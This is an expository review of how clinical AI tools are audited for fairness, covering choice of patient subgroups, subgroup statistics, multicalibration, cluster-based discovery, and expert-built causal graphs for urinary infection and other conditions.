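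This argument suits medicine well. A tool that misses a dialysis patient's heart attack harms that patient, even though few people are prejudiced against dialysis patients. Doctors also often know before a tool is in use which patients' results are hard to interpret. A single list of protected attributes written for employers, landlords and hospitals cannot include that knowledge.

*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Skin cancer tools tend to fail when their training images include too few dark skin tones, so the attribute to test is skin tone, which race captures only roughly. In liver transplantation, a score used to help decide who receives an organ relies on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. Women usually have less creatinine than men, so the score underestimates their kidney problems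 and lowers their chance of a transplant. An auditor working from a list of legally protected attributes would find this gap by comparing women with men, but would need medical knowledge to trace it to creatinine.

Under this approach, developers reconsider the attributes for every application and give a clinical reason for each one they include. Liu and colleagues mention health conditions, hospital, height and weight, and the clinician's experience as possible sources of bias.

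### What researchers test at present

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (2025) reviews which groups health researchers compare. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for work published between 2020 and 2024 and kept 73 studies that tested fairness between groups. Demographic attributes appeared in 66 of them (90%), mainly sex (49 studies), race or ethnicity (47) and age (26). Socioeconomic attributes, most often insurance, appeared in 14 (19%), clinical ones such as cancer type in 10 (14%), and institutional ones such as scanner or hospital location in 4 (5%). Some studies fell into more than one category.

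None of the 73 used disability, although all three statutory lists include it. A few compared patients by conditions such as Parkinson's disease, which the law would often treat as a disability, but did not use that label.

The larger review by Liu and colleagues covers 467 studies and shows a similar pattern. Race or ethnicity appeared in 56%, sex or gender in 52% and age in 30%. Two-thirds of the studies used only public datasets, which suggests that researchers chose attributes partly for convenience, since they can compare only groups labeled in their data. Clinicians took part in 33 studies, mostly to judge a model's outputs or to test how doctors worked with it.

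### Eleven groups from three Stanford tools

Mahamadou and colleagues also studied three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. LabAlert predicts whether a patient's next laboratory result will be stable, so that doctors can skip tests of little value. HeartRead uses recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) to identify patients who may have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about 1 person in 500. SendOff predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and the hospital would use it to choose whom to support after they leave.

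Between August 2024 and January 2025, interviewers spoke to 20 clinicians, developers and patients individually and to eight other patients in two focus groups. Among other questions, they asked whether any patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed, and the answers produced 11 groups.

| Tool | Group | Who named it | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Patients on anticoagulants (blood thinners) | A clinician | High risk of bleeding, so doctors want tests even when results look stable |
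| LabAlert | Patients with few platelets | The same clinician | The same |
| LabAlert | Patients having chemotherapy | The same clinician | The same |
| LabAlert | Patients on dialysis | A second clinician | Results fluctuate and may confuse the tool |
| LabAlert | Patients with long hospital stays | A developer | They have more unnecessary tests, so may benefit most |
| LabAlert | Patients with cancer, heart disease or sepsis | A second developer | Their clinical situations differ |
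| HeartRead | Young Black athletes | A developer | A normal ECG can look like disease |
| SendOff | Patients with limited English | A clinician and a patient focus group | They may misunderstand instructions about medicines |
| SendOff | Patients who are poor, uninsured or without stable housing | Clinicians, developers and patients | General vulnerability |
| SendOff | Patients from outside Stanford | A patient | Too few in the training data |
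| SendOff | Patients with mental illness, diabetes, weak immunity or frailty | A developer | Earlier versions worked less well for them |

Some of the concerns describe a specific way the tool could fail. The clinician who named anticoagulants imagined a patient recovering from a gut bleed. The patient's haemoglobin has been stable, but doctors are restarting the blood thinner and want several more days of tests in case the bleeding returns. LabAlert might advise against the next test because the earlier results were stable. It receives data on medications, so it may already allow for this, but only evaluating it on such patients would show whether it does.

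The developer who named young Black athletes was thinking of T-wave inversion, an ECG pattern that would suggest heart disease in someone of Northern European ancestry but can be normal in a young Black football player. Because this group is defined by race, age and sport together, an audit by race alone would mix these athletes with older Black patients and could miss the tool's errors on them.

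Language matters for SendOff because patients who cannot follow English discharge instructions may take their medicines wrongly and end up back in hospital. If the tool lacks information about language, it may rate their risk too low, and the hospital may leave them out of the programme that would help. None of the 73 papers compared patients by English proficiency, but Liu and colleagues found language among the attributes in their larger set of studies.

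The interviews are evidence only of what people suspect, because Mahamadou and colleagues did not measure the tools' errors in any of the 11 groups. The only report of actual performance came from the SendOff developer, who gave no figures. All three tools come from one hospital system, and three of the groups come from a single clinician's answer. The clinician who named dialysis patients could not think of any racial inequity in LabAlert, but one could have gone unnoticed, since doctors see patients one at a time and cannot directly see a tool's error rates by race.

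### A breast-screening tool that passed on race and age

In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of a tool from the Korean company Lunit that reads three-dimensional mammograms. They used 163,449 screening examinations from four hospitals in the Emory network in the United States. At Lunit's commercial cut-off, the tool caught 73% of the 1,368 cancers that screening had detected.

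| Group | Cancers | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 653 | 71% | 0.91 |
| White women | 619 | 77% | 0.92 |
| Under 50 | 182 | 71% | 0.93 |
| 75 and over | 188 | 81% | 0.91 |
| Invasive cancer | 914 | 83% | 0.94 |
| Non-invasive cancer | 454 | 55% | 0.85 |
| Scan shows a mass | 236 | 85% | 0.93 |
| Scan shows calcifications | 627 | 66% | 0.80 |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues concluded that the tool's performance was robust across race, ethnicity and age but worse for non-invasive cancers, calcifications (small calcium deposits) and dense breasts. The scans may explain part of this weakness, because they show very small calcifications poorly. The tool missed nearly half of all non-invasive cancers, but an auditor who compared only demographic groups might well have passed it. Mahamadou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that fairness to protected groups does not guarantee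 fairness to everyone.

The demographic result is less reassuring than that summary suggests, because at the cut-off in use, sensitivity was six points lower for Black women than for white women. AUC, which covers every possible cut-off, was almost the same for both groups. If the true sensitivities were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.015, from a standard test on the rounded figures). At the white women's rate, the tool would have caught about 39 more of the 653 cancers in Black women. The audit is good evidence that legal attributes are not enough, but it does not show that an auditor could leave race out.

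In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran another tool for the same kind of scan, an algorithm approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on scans from women without cancer. It gave more false alarms for Black patients and for people with denser breasts, according to AJMC's *Patient Characteristics Affect AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2024), whereas Lunit's tool had a false alarm rate of 7% for both Black and white women. So an auditor cannot assume that two tools for the same job will fail the same groups.

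A performance gap between racial groups can also be a sign of a technical problem. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that a model's positive results were less often correct for Black patients at Emory, most of whose mammograms came from one type of scanner. An audit that recorded race but not scanner type would have found the gap but could not have checked whether the scanner caused it. The model's sensitivity was also only 62% for Black patients with the least dense breasts, which the overall figure for Black patients did not show.

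Attributes chosen this way are most useful when they are known at the time the tool runs. A hospital can send every scan with calcifications to a second radiologist, but it cannot do the same for non-invasive cancers, because nobody knows that a cancer is non-invasive until after the biopsy.

### Testing every combination

An algorithm can check every group that the data allow, including groups that nobody thinks of in interviews. The main reason to do this is fairness gerrymandering, in which a model can look fair on each attribute separately and still treat people with some combinations of attributes badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) addresses this problem.

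Suppose a test set has 100 ill patients in each of four groups. The tool catches 95 of the younger women, 95 of the older men, 55 of the older women and 55 of the younger men. Its sensitivity is (95 + 55) / 200 = 75% for women, and also for men, younger patients and older patients. Separate audits by sex and by age would show no difference in sensitivity, although the tool misses 45% of the ill older women and younger men and only 5% of the other ill patients.

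The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. With five yes/no attributes, such as female, over 65, diabetic, on dialysis and needing an interpreter, each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored when defining a subgroup. That gives 3⁵ = 243 definitions, or 242 subgroups after leaving out the definition that ignores all five attributes and so covers the whole population. Ten attributes give 59,048 subgroups.

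If an auditor tests each of the 242 groups at the 5% level and the tool has no real gaps, the expected number of false alarms is about 12 (242 × 0.05). Because the groups overlap, the false alarms will tend to cluster, but their expected number stays the same. A finding that the tool fails older diabetic women would then mean little without more evidence.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 242 comparisons then needs a p-value below about 0.0002 to count as significant. The correction makes false alarms rare but also makes real gaps harder to detect. If the tool's usual sensitivity is 80%, a subgroup sensitivity of 70% is statistically significant in a single test once the subgroup has about 62 ill patients. With the correction, the subgroup needs about 220.

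Few datasets are large enough for choosing attributes by where a tool fails. In a British study of 45,602 women, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases, even though the researchers examined one attribute at a time. Brown-Mulry and colleagues counted 215 combinations of race, ethnicity, breast density, cancer type and imaging finding among their 1,368 cancers, an average of about six per combination.

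Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Checking every group in a large collection is hard in the worst case, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), but ordinary machine-learning methods usually manage it.

### Groups that a computer finds

Multicalibration builds a similar search into the model. A risk score is calibrated if, among patients who receive a score of 20%, about 20% have the disease. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) extends this requirement to many overlapping groups at once. In a simplified form, for every group g in a chosen collection and every score v,

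|P(Y = 1 | score = v, patient in g) − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The paper motivates this with a group in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. A model that gives everyone in the group a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole and useless to each half. Requiring calibration within each half forces the model to tell them apart.

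Doctors can apply the method to scores already in use. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes work by Barda and colleagues, who recalibrated a heart disease score and a fracture score on more than a million patients each. They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and required at least 5,000 patients per group. That minimum makes the estimates reliable, but most of the groups that the Stanford interviewees named would be too small to meet it in all but the largest health systems.

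Somebody still has to choose the attributes. The real-data tests in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) use a fixed list of groups drawn from recorded data, as is common. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that multicalibration may therefore overlook groups that nobody specified. Multicalibration can also correct a score without explaining the error. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjusted the Framingham heart disease score for Japanese American and Hispanic men and Native American women without discussing why it had overestimated their risk.

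Subgroup discovery does not require a list of attributes chosen in advance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. They used a general-purpose image model to describe each X-ray numerically, combined that description with the trained model's score, and used an algorithm to group similar images into 15 clusters. They then measured errors in each cluster on images not used to form the clusters, and compared the clusters with recorded attributes to see what their members had in common.

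| | Sensitivity, lowest to highest | Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes (sex, age, race, type of view and others) | 39% to 60% | 6 of 17 |
| Discovered clusters | 10% to 98% | 7 of 15 |

Men with a high body mass index were common in the cluster with a sensitivity of 10%. Sensitivity was 48% for men overall and 47% for the most obese patients, so neither attribute alone would have revealed the problem. Another cluster, with a sensitivity of 37%, had an unusually high share of patients who needed an interpreter and more patients with tubes and other support devices. Some clusters did not correspond to anything in the records.

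The clustering method may have produced part of this wide range. The algorithm used the model's own scores, so it could group images with high scores together. Such a cluster will have high sensitivity and many false alarms whoever the patients are, and a cluster with low scores will have low sensitivity. One cluster had a sensitivity of 98%, but only 2% of its patients without an enlarged heart were correctly cleared. When Bissoto and colleagues compared AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, only that cluster differed significantly from the rest. This is reason to be cautious about claims that discovered groups reveal much larger disparities than recorded ones.

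Bissoto and colleagues propose that when the algorithm finds a cluster of images on which the model performs badly, medical experts examine the images to work out why. If they find a medical cause, developers may need to recalibrate the model for those patients. If the type of view distorts the image, the patient may need another scan. If the experts find no explanation, the hospital can still send such images to a specialist.

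### Objections to an open list

Adding dialysis and scanner type to the list of protected attributes may weaken protection against discrimination. A hospital that sees race as one attribute among forty might treat a racial gap as one more technical fault. An open list could also let a developer drop race because no clinician could think of a reason for a racial gap.

Mahamadou and colleagues avoid the second danger because they want to expand the list of groups, not replace it. An auditor can test the legally protected groups for every tool and add other groups relevant to that tool. A performance gap for a protected group still has legal significance, and a gap for dialysis patients falls under the hospital's duty of care.

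Dilution also has a statistical form, which is easier to overlook. The difference in sensitivity between Black and white women in the breast-screening audit would be significant in a single planned test, but far from significant as one of 242 tests under a Bonferroni correction. The auditor should first run the few comparisons that the law suggests, with their own 5% allowance for false alarms, and treat the wider search as a source of leads to confirm on new patients. If the search produces 12 false alarms and the auditor retests each at the 5% level on fresh data, an average of 0.6 will survive.

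Selective reporting is a more serious problem, and a legal list of attributes makes it harder to do. The usual answer is to choose the groups before anyone sees the results and publish every comparison. *KAISEN* (2026) is an example of this design, with race, sex, age, 12 social attributes such as insurance and housing, and three combinations chosen in advance, though its data are synthetic. Asking clinicians and patients to name groups also makes it harder for a developer to leave out a known weakness.

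A legal list does not remove this risk. Lunit helped fund the breast-screening audit and employed three of its authors, who still reported that the tool detected non-invasive cancers poorly. The paper also calls performance robust across race, despite the six-point gap in sensitivity. Readers can question that description because the paper gives the figures for each group.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patients on whom clinical models disagree, recommends that auditors also report how likely they were to detect a gap of a given size. Without that information, a hospital may take "no significant difference" in a group of 35 patients as evidence that the tool is safe for them.

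The objection about missing data applies to some attributes more than others. Mahamadou and colleagues concede that hospitals do not reliably record limited English or unstable housing, and they propose standard fields for preferred language, use of an interpreter and housing. They would ask clinicians and patients which few attributes matter most for each tool, because collecting everything would be expensive and intrude on privacy. Most of the clinical groups from the Stanford interviews are easier to identify, because hospitals have to know who is on dialysis, chemotherapy or anticoagulants to treat them. Data on legally protected attributes are often missing too. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices came with information on race or ethnicity.

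An auditor may also lack reliable diagnoses. In the earlier example of the 50 ill women whom clinicians missed, a search through all 242 subgroups would find no errors. Multicalibration would not help either, because the score would already match the records in every group. A clinician who suspects that colleagues overlook the disease in women could still point out the problem, because that suspicion does not depend on the diagnoses in the dataset.

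## The view that clinicians should build the causal model

Clinicians know how patients are diagnosed as well as how they become ill, so a clinician can suspect that colleagues overlook a disease in women. On one view, an audit needs this knowledge in the form of a causal graph, and clinicians who treat the disease should help draw it.

The argument starts from a limit on data. Suppose hospital records show that children with fever often have a high white cell count. For any two variables A and B,

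P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

A graph with an arrow from fever to white cell count fits the records exactly as well as one with the arrow reversed, or one in which an unrecorded infection causes both. A paediatrician would immediately pick the graph with the infection, using medical knowledge that the records don't contain.

Adding variables helps identify the causal graph only in some cases. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are unrelated among patients with the same value of B, so observational data cannot distinguish them. The graph A → B ← C, in which two causes share an effect, can be distinguished from the other three. Urine cultures have this structure, since bacteria grow in the dish when a child has an infection and also when the sample picks up bacteria from the skin. But an algorithm could find the structure only if the data had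 separate columns for infection and contamination, and hospital records have neither.

Ferrara notes that causal discovery algorithms typically assume that the data include all the causes, and argues that experts must supplement the algorithms, though the experts may disagree. Zanna and Ferreira (2026) show in *Causal Humility* that, without this help, different algorithms can find a path from a protected attribute in a dataset, miss it or leave the question open.

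Doctors and laboratory staff know how bacteria reach the bladder, how nurses collect urine from babies and which culture results laboratories treat as significant. Auditors have only the record to work from, so they need to know how urine is collected and how cultures are judged as much as how bacteria reach the bladder.

### Building a graph of urinary infection in children

Urinary tract infections are hard to diagnose in children too young to describe pain, and it is hard to collect uncontaminated urine from them. Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022), in *Urinary tract infections in children*, describe how they built a causal model of the problem at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their data covered 431 episodes in 391 children under 13 who came to the emergency department between May 2019 and November 2020. Doctors had suspected an infection, sent urine for culture and prescribed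 antibiotics in every case.

A core team of four drafted a graph from early data and their own knowledge of medicine and modelling, then took it to workshops with nine specialists. Together, the two groups covered emergency paediatrics, general paediatrics, kidney medicine, infectious diseases and microbiology, epidemiology, and laboratory science. The specialists confirmed, corrected or added arrows in a moderated discussion. The core team then described every arrow in words and collected further comments in writing and in one-to-one meetings. The finished "expert graph" had 29 variables.

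That graph recorded what the specialists believed, whether or not anyone could measure it. To make predictions, the team converted it into a Bayesian network, a causal graph in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. The team simplified some parts of the graph and expanded others. In the expert graph, for example, bacteria reach the urinary tract from the skin or, rarely, through the blood. The team dropped the blood route, merged "bacteria on the skin" with "bacteria in the urinary tract", and split the merged variable into three, for *E. coli*, other Gram-negative bacteria, and Gram-positive bacteria. The resulting network had 36 variables, six of them unobserved.

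The team could estimate most of the tables by counting cases in the hospital data. For the unobserved variables, they surveyed the specialists and used the answers as starting values. An algorithm then refined most of these values by alternately estimating the unobserved variables and updating the probabilities to match. In some tables, the specialists' values stayed fixed.

The team repeatedly fitted the network to nine-tenths of the episodes and tested its predictions on the rest. Its AUC was 0.86. Given one random child whose culture grew *E. coli* and one whose culture did not, the network would assign the first child a higher probability of growth 86% of the time. This is a good result for predicting cultures, but nobody could measure how well the network identifies infections, because nobody observed those directly.

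The network also estimated that 68% of the episodes were real infections. The specialists' average estimate in the survey was the same, but this agreement confirms little because their estimate was one of the network's inputs.

### What the specialists added

The specialists' graph links three processes: how a child becomes infected, how a sample becomes contaminated, and how doctors reach and revise a diagnosis. It has separate variables for having an infection, having bacteria in the sample that did not cause the illness, and receiving a diagnosis. An analyst with only the hospital's spreadsheet might have drawn an arrow from "infection" to "symptoms" and used the culture result to stand for infection.

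In the graph, a child's sex, age and, for boys, circumcision affect how densely bacteria live on the skin around the urethra and how easily the child can give a clean sample. Dense skin bacteria make both infection and contamination of the sample more likely. Sex can therefore affect the culture result through infection or through contamination alone. The Standard Fairness Model would count both as indirect effects, although only the first involves a disease.

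The separation changes how to read a culture. The network estimated that 26% of the cultures that grew *E. coli* came from children without an *E. coli* infection, and that only 84% of *E. coli* infections showed up in culture. Earlier antibiotics are one reason cultures miss infections. *E. coli* grew in 21% of episodes in which the child was already taking antibiotics and in 52% of the others.

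One of the team's hypothetical patients is an irritable, feverish baby boy who has already had antibiotics. If his culture grows *E. coli* but his dipstick test shows no nitrites (a by-product of some bacteria), the network's estimated chance of an *E. coli* infection is 46%. If no *E. coli* grows but the dipstick shows nitrites and a blood test shows strong inflammation, the estimate is 77%.

### An audit by sex, scored against cultures

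Ramsay and colleagues do not discuss fairness, but their graph implies that an audit by sex could go badly wrong if the auditor scored a tool against culture results. Measured contamination rates help explain how. In *Catheter-Obtained Urine Culture Contamination Among Young Infants*, Bahat, Apelman Cipele and colleagues (2021) followed 143 infants up to two months old on one Israeli ward. Staff collected the urine by catheter, and 37% of the girls' samples and 18% of the boys' were contaminated.

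Suppose 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys have those contamination rates. To isolate the effect of contamination, the example gives both sexes a 30% infection rate, whether or not their samples are contaminated. (*Urine collection methods and dipstick testing in non-toilet-trained children* cites the same figure as an estimate of the share of contaminated samples that hide a real infection.) Clean samples always give the right answer. The tool under audit is perfect, so it flags only the 300 infected girls and 300 infected boys.

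The audit's result depends on how the contaminated samples are classified. When several organisms grow, laboratories typically report "mixed growth". This neither confirms nor excludes an infection, but an auditor may code it as negative. A contaminated sample that grows a single organism can look like an infected one.

| | Contaminated samples scored as "not infected" | Contaminated samples scored as "infected" |
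|---|---|---|
| Infected according to culture, girls and boys | 189 and 246 | 559 and 426 |
| Apparent sensitivity, girls and boys | 100% and 100% | 54% and 70% |
| Apparent false alarm rate, girls and boys | 14% and 7% | 0% and 0% |

The tool made no mistakes under either scoring rule. With the first rule, it seems to raise twice as many false alarms for girls, but raising the cut-off for girls would make it miss infected girls. With the second, it seems to overlook infections in girls, but lowering their cut-off would lead to healthy girls getting antibiotics they do not need.

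A bad tool can also pass, as in the earlier example of the 50 missed women. Under the first scoring rule, a tool that reproduced the culture results would get a perfect score, although its true sensitivity would be 63% for girls and 82% for boys.

Hospitals differ in which of the two errors they are likely to make. All the contaminated cultures in the Israeli study grew at least two organisms, which suggests the error in the first column. The Perth laboratory reported mixed growth in only 7 of 431 episodes, and many of the single-organism results were misleading by the network's estimates, which suggests the error in the second. Excluding contaminated samples would remove twice as many girls as boys. The excluded children would probably also differ from the rest, because dense skin bacteria raise the risk of both contamination and infection.

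The contamination rates are uncertain. Bahat and colleagues found no effect of circumcision, but only 13 boys in their study were uncircumcised, and they cite an earlier study in which uncircumcised boys had the highest risk of all. Since circumcision is often a religious practice, an audit by religion or ethnicity could be distorted in the same way. The sex difference may be larger in adults. *Rapid screening of urinary tract infections* reports contamination in 24.7% of women's samples and 3.9% of men's in one hospital cohort.

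Even a good causal graph cannot account for patients who were never in the data. The Perth dataset includes only episodes in which a doctor suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics, and 73% of these episodes involved girls. If doctors there were slower to suspect infections in boys, the boys they missed would not appear in the dataset.

### Where eight experts disagreed

One way to avoid the problem with cultures is to score a tool against the network's own estimate of who is infected. That estimate depends heavily on the specialists' numbers, which varied widely on one question.

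Ramsay and colleagues asked eight experts how readily different bacteria cause an infection once they are living on the skin of an otherwise healthy child. The experts rated two classes of bacteria relative to *E. coli*, which was set at 1. Their ratings ranged from 0.75 to 2 for other Gram-negative bacteria and from 0.2 to 2.75, almost a fourteenfold difference, for Gram-positive bacteria. Gram-positive growth often comes from contamination, and specialists dispute whether some of these organisms cause urinary infections at all.

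The team then varied the starting probabilities for the infecting organism by 20% in either direction. The predicted share of episodes that were real infections ranged from 44% to 87%. *E. coli* remained the most common cause throughout, but Ramsay and colleagues concluded that the network was not ready to tell the organisms apart.

In 431 episodes, a range of 44% to 87% means between about 190 and 375 infected children. A tool that correctly identified 180 of them would have a sensitivity of 95% if 190 were infected and 48% if 375 were. The same uncertainty affects any comparison between girls and boys, unless the auditor has reason to think the error is equal in both.

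The experts disagreed much less about the arrows. Ramsay and colleagues judged a full formal consensus procedure unnecessary because they considered many of the causal relationships intuitive and uncontroversial. The Perth project therefore supports a limited version of the view, that clinicians are a good source for the structure of the graph but a weaker one for the strength of its hidden links.

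However, the specialists settled the arrows in open discussion and gave the numbers in a survey. People who answer separately have more room to differ, so a survey about the arrows might have revealed more disagreement too. This matters because fairness researchers already use such graphs as a standard. For instance, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) scores algorithms against an expert-drawn graph of heart failure.

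### Dominant voices

Groups of experts usually outperform individuals when they pool their knowledge well, but a professor's presence can change what junior colleagues are willing to say. In *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023) list common problems, including deference to status, groupthink and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first suggestion). Their team overlaps with the one in Perth.

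The Delphi method is the best-known attempt to prevent this. Participants answer separately and anonymously, a facilitator shows them the group's answers, and they revise their own over several rounds. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) adapted it to causal graphs in *BARD*, software in which each person must publish a first attempt before seeing anyone else's, and a moderator can guide the discussion that follows. They designed the anonymity to stop groups from following "the opinionated rather than the knowledgeable".

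There is some experimental support for this. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, gave 256 people three reasoning problems of the kind that intelligence analysts face. Teams using the BARD software outscored individuals using ordinary office programs by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, though this comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from anonymity. An earlier experiment by the same group is more relevant, because it found that even minimal Delphi-style feedback improved the causal structures that people drew. The participants were not doctors, and the three problems had known right answers, which questions about the causes of a disease often do not.

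Medical teams have used various procedures. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022) based their guidance on a single online workshop about the effects of written online consultations in English general practice. In *Central venous catheter infections*, Schults, Wu and colleagues (2025) modelled bloodstream infections that start from a catheter in a large vein. In *International Delphi consensus on acute kidney injury*, Kashani, Ninan and colleagues (2026) surveyed specialists in kidney medicine and intensive care.

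| Graph | Participants | Separate views before group discussion | Who turned the views into arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (Ramsay and colleagues) | 4 core team members, 9 other specialists | Not reported for the arrows | Core team drafted, specialists revised |
| Online consultation (Rodrigues and colleagues) | 20, including 3 patients | No | Facilitators, then the researchers |
| Catheter infection (Schults and colleagues) | 11 interviews, then a workshop of 17 | Yes, in interviews | Researchers drafted and revised |
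| COVID-19 (Mascaro and colleagues) | 35 experts | Partly, in surveys | Modellers, during workshops |
| Kidney injury (Kashani and colleagues) | 49 in the first survey round | Yes, in ratings; no group discussion | Researchers, after the survey |

Individual interviews, as in the catheter study, let a nurse disagree with a consultant in private. Those interviews included three nurses and eight doctors, and the workshop added pharmacists. Mascaro and colleagues considered a strict Delphi process too slow for busy clinicians during a pandemic. They relied on a moderator and then showed the results to people who had not helped produce them. Of the 11 follow-up meetings that reviewed a workshop graph, 10 involved new experts. The Perth team had no comparable outside check, because the specialists who judged whether the network was clinically useful had also helped build it.

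The kidney study came closest to a standard Delphi process, but its participants rated statements such as "hemodynamic instability is a leading cause" and never voted on the arrows. A statement passed if at least 75% of participants scored it 8 or more out of 10. Kashani and colleagues then drew the arrows themselves. Their graph includes urinary obstruction as a cause of kidney injury, although support for it never rose above 35%. Obstruction can injure the kidneys, and the low figure probably reflects how rarely it does so in intensive care. Votes on how common a cause is are therefore weak evidence about whether an arrow belongs in the graph.

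It might be better to have clinicians draft the causal graph first. *Developing DELPHI expert consensus rules for a digital twin model* describes how a committee of clinicians drafted a graph of acute stroke care, which was then turned into 20 main statements for outside experts to assess. An auditor could also ask each expert separately whether each arrow from a protected attribute should stay in the graph.

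Anonymity also does not change who is on the panel. Most of the kidney specialists worked in the United States, and only 24% of the panel were intensive care doctors without kidney training, which Kashani and colleagues think may have shaped the results. None of these procedures can correct a mistake the whole panel shares, such as a false belief about racial biology.

### What the procedures cost and leave out

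Clinicians' time is expensive. The 35 COVID-19 experts spent 126 hours in workshops and meetings, not counting the modellers' own work. *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* (Cypko, Salim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier projects where a simplified network of 94 variables took about 40 hours of teamwork and one with more than 1,000 variables took two to three years. A hospital would struggle to pay for a new graph for each of its diagnostic tools.

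Short workshops save time but shift decisions back to the researchers. The workshop run by Rodrigues and colleagues lasted two and a half hours. They hoped participants would draw on the shared screen, but people new to causal graphs found this hard, so the facilitators drew for them. They planned to start with every possible arrow and ask which ones to remove, since omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. Time ran out, and the researchers settled the remaining arrows themselves. When they later emailed the graphs out for checking, few people replied.

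Clinicians also have to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking. Ramsay and colleagues found that doctors were used to flow charts that tell them which test or treatment comes next, and struggled to treat the true diagnosis as something nobody ever observes. In a study by Cypko and colleagues, four clinicians built cancer-staging networks with the help of software. The more experienced ones drew larger networks but still occasionally got the causal relations wrong.

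The workshop on online consultations shows how this effort can help. For one outcome, the use of hospital services, participants and researchers each listed confounders, the researchers mostly from published studies. Seven appeared on both lists. Only the researchers listed six others, including the patient's gender, and only the participants listed the patient's digital literacy and level of English. The final graph included all 15, so it covered gender as well as language, which is a protected attribute under the EU Charter.

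The purpose of a graph also determines which attributes remain visible in it. Schults and colleagues wanted to plan clinical trials, so they combined age, sex and similar characteristics into a single "background factors" variable and left out hospital staffing. Mascaro and colleagues left age out of their COVID-19 graphs because its direct effects were not yet clear. Each choice is reasonable for the graph's purpose, but an auditor cannot use the first graph to trace the effect of sex or the second to trace the effect of age. Clinicians who build a graph for a fairness audit need to know from the start which groups the auditor will compare.

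## The view that templates, algorithms or language models can build it

On a rival view, auditors should get the causal graph from a general template, an algorithm that infers arrows from data, or a language model trained on the medical literature, because a panel of specialists would take too long to consider every pair of variables in a health record. The Perth graph of urinary infection had 29 variables, which gives 406 pairs. Health records hold hundreds or thousands of variables. One schizophrenia model has 1,570 inputs, or about 1.2 million pairs, and a panel that spent a minute on each would need about ten years of full-time work.

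Some newer tools strengthen this case because their inputs have no names. A foundation model, which learns from health records before anyone chooses a disease to predict, can compress a patient's history into 768 numbers, and no clinician can say whether the 200th number affects the 300th. Hospitals also adopt tools faster than experts can check them. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, report that about 70% of US hospitals have predictive models in their record systems, and describe an "expertise bottleneck" in monitoring them. Another advantage of a fixed template, as with a legal list of attributes, is that a developer cannot easily adjust it to make a tool pass a fairness check.

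### One template for every health record

Kashyap and colleagues, whose heart attack results appeared earlier, map any health record onto the Standard Fairness Model in the same way. The whole clinical record, including past diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, goes into the mediators (W). The confounders (Z) are the patient's other demographic details, illnesses known beforehand and frequency of visits. Visit frequency is a rough stand-in for things the record leaves out, such as access to care and trust in doctors. This mapping doesn't require anyone to specify the causal links between variables within W or within Z.

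Kashyap and colleagues tried the template on four diseases, each time predicting which patients who already had related symptoms or illnesses would later receive the diagnosis. The first three tasks in the table use records from a large urban hospital with 5.3 million patients. The schizophrenia task uses insurance claims for 25 million people in 11 states from Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes. Each cell gives the effect in the recorded diagnoses, then the effect in the output of a baseline model with no fairness correction.

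| Task and starting group | Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, in people with heart disease | Men against women | 0.003 → 0.073 | 0.008 → 0.153 | −0.001 → −0.005 |
| Lupus, in people with a related symptom or prescription | Men against women | −0.002 → −0.038 | 0.000 → −0.012 | 0.000 → −0.002 |
| Type 2 diabetes, in people at risk | Black against white patients | 0.014 → 0.033 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.002 → 0.003 |
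| Schizophrenia, in people with a diagnosis of psychosis | Black against white patients | 0.018 → 0.120 | 0.017 → 0.015 | −0.016 → −0.069 |

In all four tasks, the direct effect was larger in the model than in the data. Part of the increase may come from a difference in scale, as with heart attacks. But a change of scale should enlarge every effect, and in schizophrenia the direct effect grew almost sevenfold while the indirect effect barely changed. The model seems to have relied on race more than the clinicians did.

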